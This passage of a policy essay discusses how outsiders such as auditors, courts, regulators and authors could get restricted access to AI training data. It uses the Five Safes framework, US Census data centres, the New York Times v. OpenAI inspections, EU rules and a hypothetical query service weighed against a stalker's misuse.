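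OpenSAFELY's *Releasing research outputs from the Level 4 server* describes a similar system for patient records in England, in which researchers remove risky figures themselves before trained staff check the rest. This takes a lot of labour, and *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs* (2022), which offers software to automate part of it, cites a warning that there are already too few staff. Checkers also have to compare each new result with earlier releases, because the difference between them can reveal information about an individual.

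### The Five Safes

Many agencies organise these controls with the Five Safes, a framework that the UK's Office for National Statistics developed in 2003. Ritchie's *The 'Five Safes'* gives the question behind each part. The last column of the table applies these questions to an audit of the patient forum in the training data of Heron, the invented language model.

| Part | Question | Audit of Heron's forum posts |
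|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this an appropriate use of the data? | The auditor wants to measure how much medical information the posts contain |
| Safe people | Can the users be trusted with it? | The auditor has had training and has no ties to the developer |
| Safe settings | Does the facility prevent unauthorised use? | The posts stay on a computer with no internet connection |
| Safe data | Could the data itself identify someone? | Software has removed names and email addresses |
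| Safe outputs | Could the results identify someone? | The report gives percentages and quotes no posts |

Stronger controls in one row can make up for weaker ones in another. If the auditor needs to check whether the software removed the names, the developer can supply the original posts in a more secure room. Ritchie recommends settling the purpose, people and setting first, and removing detail from the data only if some risk remains.

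Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts object in *Not fit for Purpose* (2020) that the framework has no standard for how safe is safe enough, treats risk as fixed over time, and doesn't favour strong technical protections such as differential privacy. Ritchie acknowledges that the framework only organises decisions and doesn't specify what they should be. An organisation could therefore fill in all five rows and still run an unsafe service.

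Culnane and colleagues also doubt that anyone can identify safe people. Intelligence agencies vet their staff thoroughly, and some still betray them. Many breaches involve little more than curiosity about a neighbour, friend or partner, and the temptation is greatest when people are unlikely to be caught.

### Cost, delay and exclusion

The Census Bureau tells researchers to allow at least three to four months for clearance, and they can apply only after the bureau approves their project. The proposal takes another 12 weeks and checking the results takes six, so a researcher could easily spend seven months waiting. For non-citizens, clearance takes four to six months, according to the Northwest data centre, NWFSRDC. Applicants must have the backing of a US institution and have lived in the US for three of the past five years.

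The Census Bureau's *FSRDC Network Fees* lists a minimum of $3,000 per project for data from the National Center for Health Statistics, plus a possible $1,800 for clearance. Individual centres can also charge for access. Linking a researcher's own data about people to the Bureau's records costs at least $25,000 per dataset.

The centres do produce valuable research. In *How Does Data Access Shape Science*, Nagaraj and Tranchero studied the network's spread across the country and found that access helped economists publish more articles in leading journals and get cited more often in policy documents. Some of the benefit reached economists who didn't use the data themselves.

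People outside universities benefit less directly. A project described by America's DataHub had trouble recruiting non-profit and government groups for a survey about access, apparently because they didn't see the centres as relevant to them. In the UK, the Royal Statistical Society found that charities, companies and civil society groups had particular difficulty getting data about poverty. Its *Case Study E* describes a policy researcher who must reapply whenever an agency updates a dataset, even to repeat the same analysis. The researcher can wait months to properly examine a proposed government policy.

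The US ban on adding noise to official statistics made these complaints more urgent in 2026. Jarosz, Lee and Dick (2026), in *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?*, expect public tables to lose detail, which would push more researchers into the data centres. Smaller institutions fear high costs and bottlenecks there. The Association of Public Data Users says rural officials would need special permission, a confidentiality agreement and a secure facility to see figures they now use freely.

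According to the U.S. Census Bureau, the ban doesn't cover reports that outside researchers produce in the centres. An economist could therefore publish a noise-protected table that the Bureau could not publish. This helps people who already have access, but a county planner without access would depend on a researcher choosing to study the county.

A data centre for AI training data would also need different rules about what the data may be used for. The Census Bureau forbids any commercial, regulatory or enforcement use of its restricted data. That protects people who answered a census, but the same rule for training data would shut out the authors and regulators who have the most reason to examine it.

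### Inspection by court order

Lawsuits already give some outsiders access to training data. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news publishers brought similar cases. OpenAI let the publishers' lawyers and experts search the training data on machines it had set up, rather than telling them which articles it had trained on.

The two sides described the first weeks in a joint letter to the court in November 2024. The publishers had spent 27 person-days searching and had found millions of their works. They complained that the system repeatedly broke down and asked the court to make OpenAI identify the works itself. OpenAI replied that the data came to several hundred terabytes, that the publishers had listed nearly 20 million works, and that the publishers' badly written searches had overloaded the system.

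*Stipulation and Order* (US District Court, Southern District of New York, 2025) sets the rules for inspecting Microsoft's data, which covers only post-training. Visitors must give five days' notice, sign a confidentiality agreement, show photo identification and sign a log. They work on a secured laptop in a room where phones and cameras are forbidden, and Microsoft may watch from outside. They can write down file names and the number of matches, but can't copy the data into their notes. If they want an excerpt for a court filing, Microsoft has seven business days to provide it or object, and the court settles any dispute.

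The order restricts the data to "attorneys' eyes only", so a reporter whose articles are in it would normally have to rely on a lawyer or expert to examine it. This lets the opposing side study even post-training data, the kind most likely to help someone find a jailbreak, without making it public.

The inspections produced evidence, but slowly and with bitter disputes. In July 2026 the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to penalise OpenAI. They allege that the company told the court in September 2024 that it had no efficient way to search its training data, although it had already searched for their content. They also say OpenAI's engineers erased the plaintiffs' programs and search results from one of the machines. OpenAI accused them of trying to "rewrite history" and said it had spent millions of dollars on the process, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion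 seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026).

The public copy of the publishers' motion blacks out much of the testimony it relies on, so outsiders can't easily judge who is right. In November 2026 the publishers were still awaiting a ruling on claims covering 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). Whatever the court decides about OpenAI's conduct, a developer that runs the search machines has a good deal of control over what its opponents can find, a conflict of interest that a neutral operator would remove.

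Court access can also expose people who have nothing to do with the case. The publishers obtained an order for 20 million ChatGPT conversations to see how often the chatbot repeated their articles. OpenAI said this invaded users' privacy. The judge decided that removing identifying details and limiting who could read the conversations was enough protection, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). The publishers say OpenAI then blacked out so much of the text that the judge called the sample "unusable".

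### Regulators and vetted researchers

The EU's AI Office can demand more than a developer's public summary contains. The AI Act requires most developers of general-purpose models to document where their training data came from and how they obtained and selected it, and to give the Office that documentation on request. Developers of openly released models are exempt unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Office can also ask for further information, and it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. Its staff must keep trade secrets confidential.

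The European Commission adds that the Office can require a developer to correct an inadequate summary, but leaves disputes with rights holders to mediation or the courts. The replies to the Office's first formal requests are confidential, so the public may learn what they contain only if the Commission takes action against someone.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers access to data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A national regulator decides who qualifies. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data and publish their results free of charge. A company can object that a request would endanger security or trade secrets, but must propose an alternative.

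Researchers have been able to apply for non-public data since October 2025. Many of the largest platforms have their EU headquarters in Ireland, whose regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, surveyed researchers about their plans and the barriers they faced (*Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access*, 2025). In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches, including failing to give researchers access to public data.

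Shen and colleagues cite the Digital Services Act as a legal example of access to part of a dataset (level 2b). But the Act covers research into the risks that large platforms and search engines pose in the EU, and it gives nobody a general right to inspect an AI developer's training data. Its procedure would still be a good model for such a right, because the company that holds the data doesn't choose the researchers.

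### Answering questions about single documents

A novelist who wants to know whether one book is in the training data shouldn't need a lawsuit or a research grant to find out. She needs only membership access (level 2a), which a developer could offer as a query service.

The closest EU rules come to restricted access is the European Commission's recommendation that developers answer questions about particular domains from people with a legitimate interest. It doesn't say how people should prove their interest or how soon developers should answer, and a developer can refuse without penalty. The recommendation also covers only works that rights holders themselves put on the domain. If a developer took the novel from a pirate library, it could truthfully answer no when the novelist asked whether it had taken content from her own website.

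When a developer publishes its corpus, others can build much better tools. The Allen Institute for AI, which published the training data for its Olmo models, offers a tool called OLMoTrace. It finds long passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them. This is more useful to readers who wonder where a sentence came from than to authors checking for their book. OLMoTrace's search engine, infini-gram, also has a public page where anyone can enter a phrase and count how often it appears in several open corpora.

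These search tools don't need identity checks, because anyone could download the data and search it privately. They do make searching easier for people who lack the skill or storage space to do that, including people with bad intentions. With a closed corpus, asking the developer may be the only way to find out what it contains, so the developer's safeguards matter much more.

### A novelist and a stalker

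Suppose Heron's developer opens a web page where anyone can paste in text and learn whether it was in the training data. A novelist pastes in a page of her book. A stalker pastes in a draft about an illness, which he found on a woman's laptop and which she later posted on the patient forum under a false name. The system receives a block of text from each and returns yes to both.

The novelist has learned what she was entitled to know, but the stalker has learned that the woman posted her draft somewhere. If the answer names the source, he also knows where to look for her other posts. If the service accepts short phrases, he can test guesses too. For example, if the woman begins her posts "Marigold here, diagnosed with", he can try that phrase with the names of 500 illnesses, one at a time, until the answer is yes.

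Requiring passages of at least 50 words would stop the guessing and barely inconvenience the novelist, but it would not stop a stalker who has the whole draft. The other possible safeguards also affect the two people differently.

| Safeguard | The novelist | The stalker |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of ownership | Can show a contract or publisher's record | Has to pretend that he wrote the post |
| Limit of five queries a month | Can check five books | Needs over eight years to try 500 illnesses, but only one query for the draft |
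| Answers by domain | Learns about her website, but not pirated copies | Learns that Heron used the forum, but nothing about the woman |
| Logging | Loses some privacy | May fear being caught |
| Private matching | Can check an unpublished book without revealing it | Can check the draft without revealing it |

Proof of ownership works well for published books, but people rarely have a contract for a forum post. The developer could ask the person to log in to the account used to write the post, which would stop the stalker unless he had the password. It would also stop the woman if she had deleted the account. If she used a false name to keep her illness private, she may not want to prove her identity to an AI company.

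Query limits also require some identity check, or the stalker could open 100 accounts. The limits may also be too strict for useful intermediaries. An authors' society checking 10,000 books at five a month would need 167 years, so the developer would have to give it a higher limit.

Logging deters people only if the log identifies them and somebody reads it. This fits Culnane and colleagues' point about curiosity, since someone who expects to be caught may decide not to look. But logging can't undo a disclosure that has already happened. The log would also be sensitive, because it would record who had asked about which illnesses.

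Private matching hides the question from the developer. It can work as follows:

1. The novelist's computer turns her page into a number *x*, raises it to a secret power *r* and sends the result, *x*^*r*.
2. The developer raises this to its own secret power *k* and returns *x*^(*rk*).
3. Her computer reverses the effect of *r*, which leaves *x*^*k*.
4. It looks for *x*^*k* in a list that the developer has published, with a code of this kind for every page in the corpus.

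The calculation uses only remainders after division by a very large number, which makes it infeasible to work out the secret powers. The developer never sees the page, and the novelist can't read the other codes. However, the developer also can't check who owns the text, and its log would record only that someone made a query, so private matching protects the stalker as much as the novelist. The developer could still limit the number of queries. Like other exact methods, private matching would miss a page with one changed word.

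None of these measures reliably distinguishes the two askers when the stalker has the full text and needs only one answer. It is better to limit which sources the service searches. The developer could include books, news articles and other published work but exclude the patient forum.

The service would have to announce this, or a patient might take "no" to mean that Heron never trained on her post. It would also have to apply the rule before searching, because refusing to answer only after finding a match in the forum would reveal the match.

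The patient would need another route. EU data protection law lets people ask a company what personal data it holds about them, once it has confirmed who they are. A request is slower than a search page, and the company may be unable to link her to posts written under a false name. But the stalker would have to impersonate her to make one, which is much harder than pasting text into a search page.

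### Insiders, refusals and leaks

Restricted access can favour people who already have connections. A university with a data centre on campus can get an answer that a small charity can't, and the same could easily happen with training data. Agencies could reduce the problem by waiving fees for small organisations and letting authors' societies or patient groups apply for their members. A regulator or court should decide who counts as qualified, because a developer could choose friendly auditors.

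Whoever controls access can also withdraw it. In June 2026 the SAP Portal's *Applicant User Guide*, the handbook for the shared US application system, said that the National Center for Education Statistics was accepting no new applications and had stopped reviewing existing ones. Anyone who had saved a published table would still have had it. Deadlines, written reasons and a right of appeal would make the power to refuse access harder to abuse, but they can't help much if an agency closes its whole programme. The public summary should therefore include the facts the public needs, even if researchers can also find them in a secure room.

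Auditors can leak what they see. If each auditor who takes a copy of the data has a 1% chance of leaking it, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 18% with 20 auditors and 63% with 100. Keeping the data in one place avoids most of this risk. OpenSAFELY, for example, has researchers send their code to the patient records instead of giving them a copy.

A secure room protects large datasets better than it protects short facts. An auditor could not memorise Heron's 20 million forum posts, but could easily remember that the model had no training in refusing requests about self-harm in Hausa, or that its crawler would return to a certain site next Tuesday. Confidentiality agreements and penalties are the main protection for such facts. The developer can also fill the gap in the safety data or change the crawl date before the auditor leaves.
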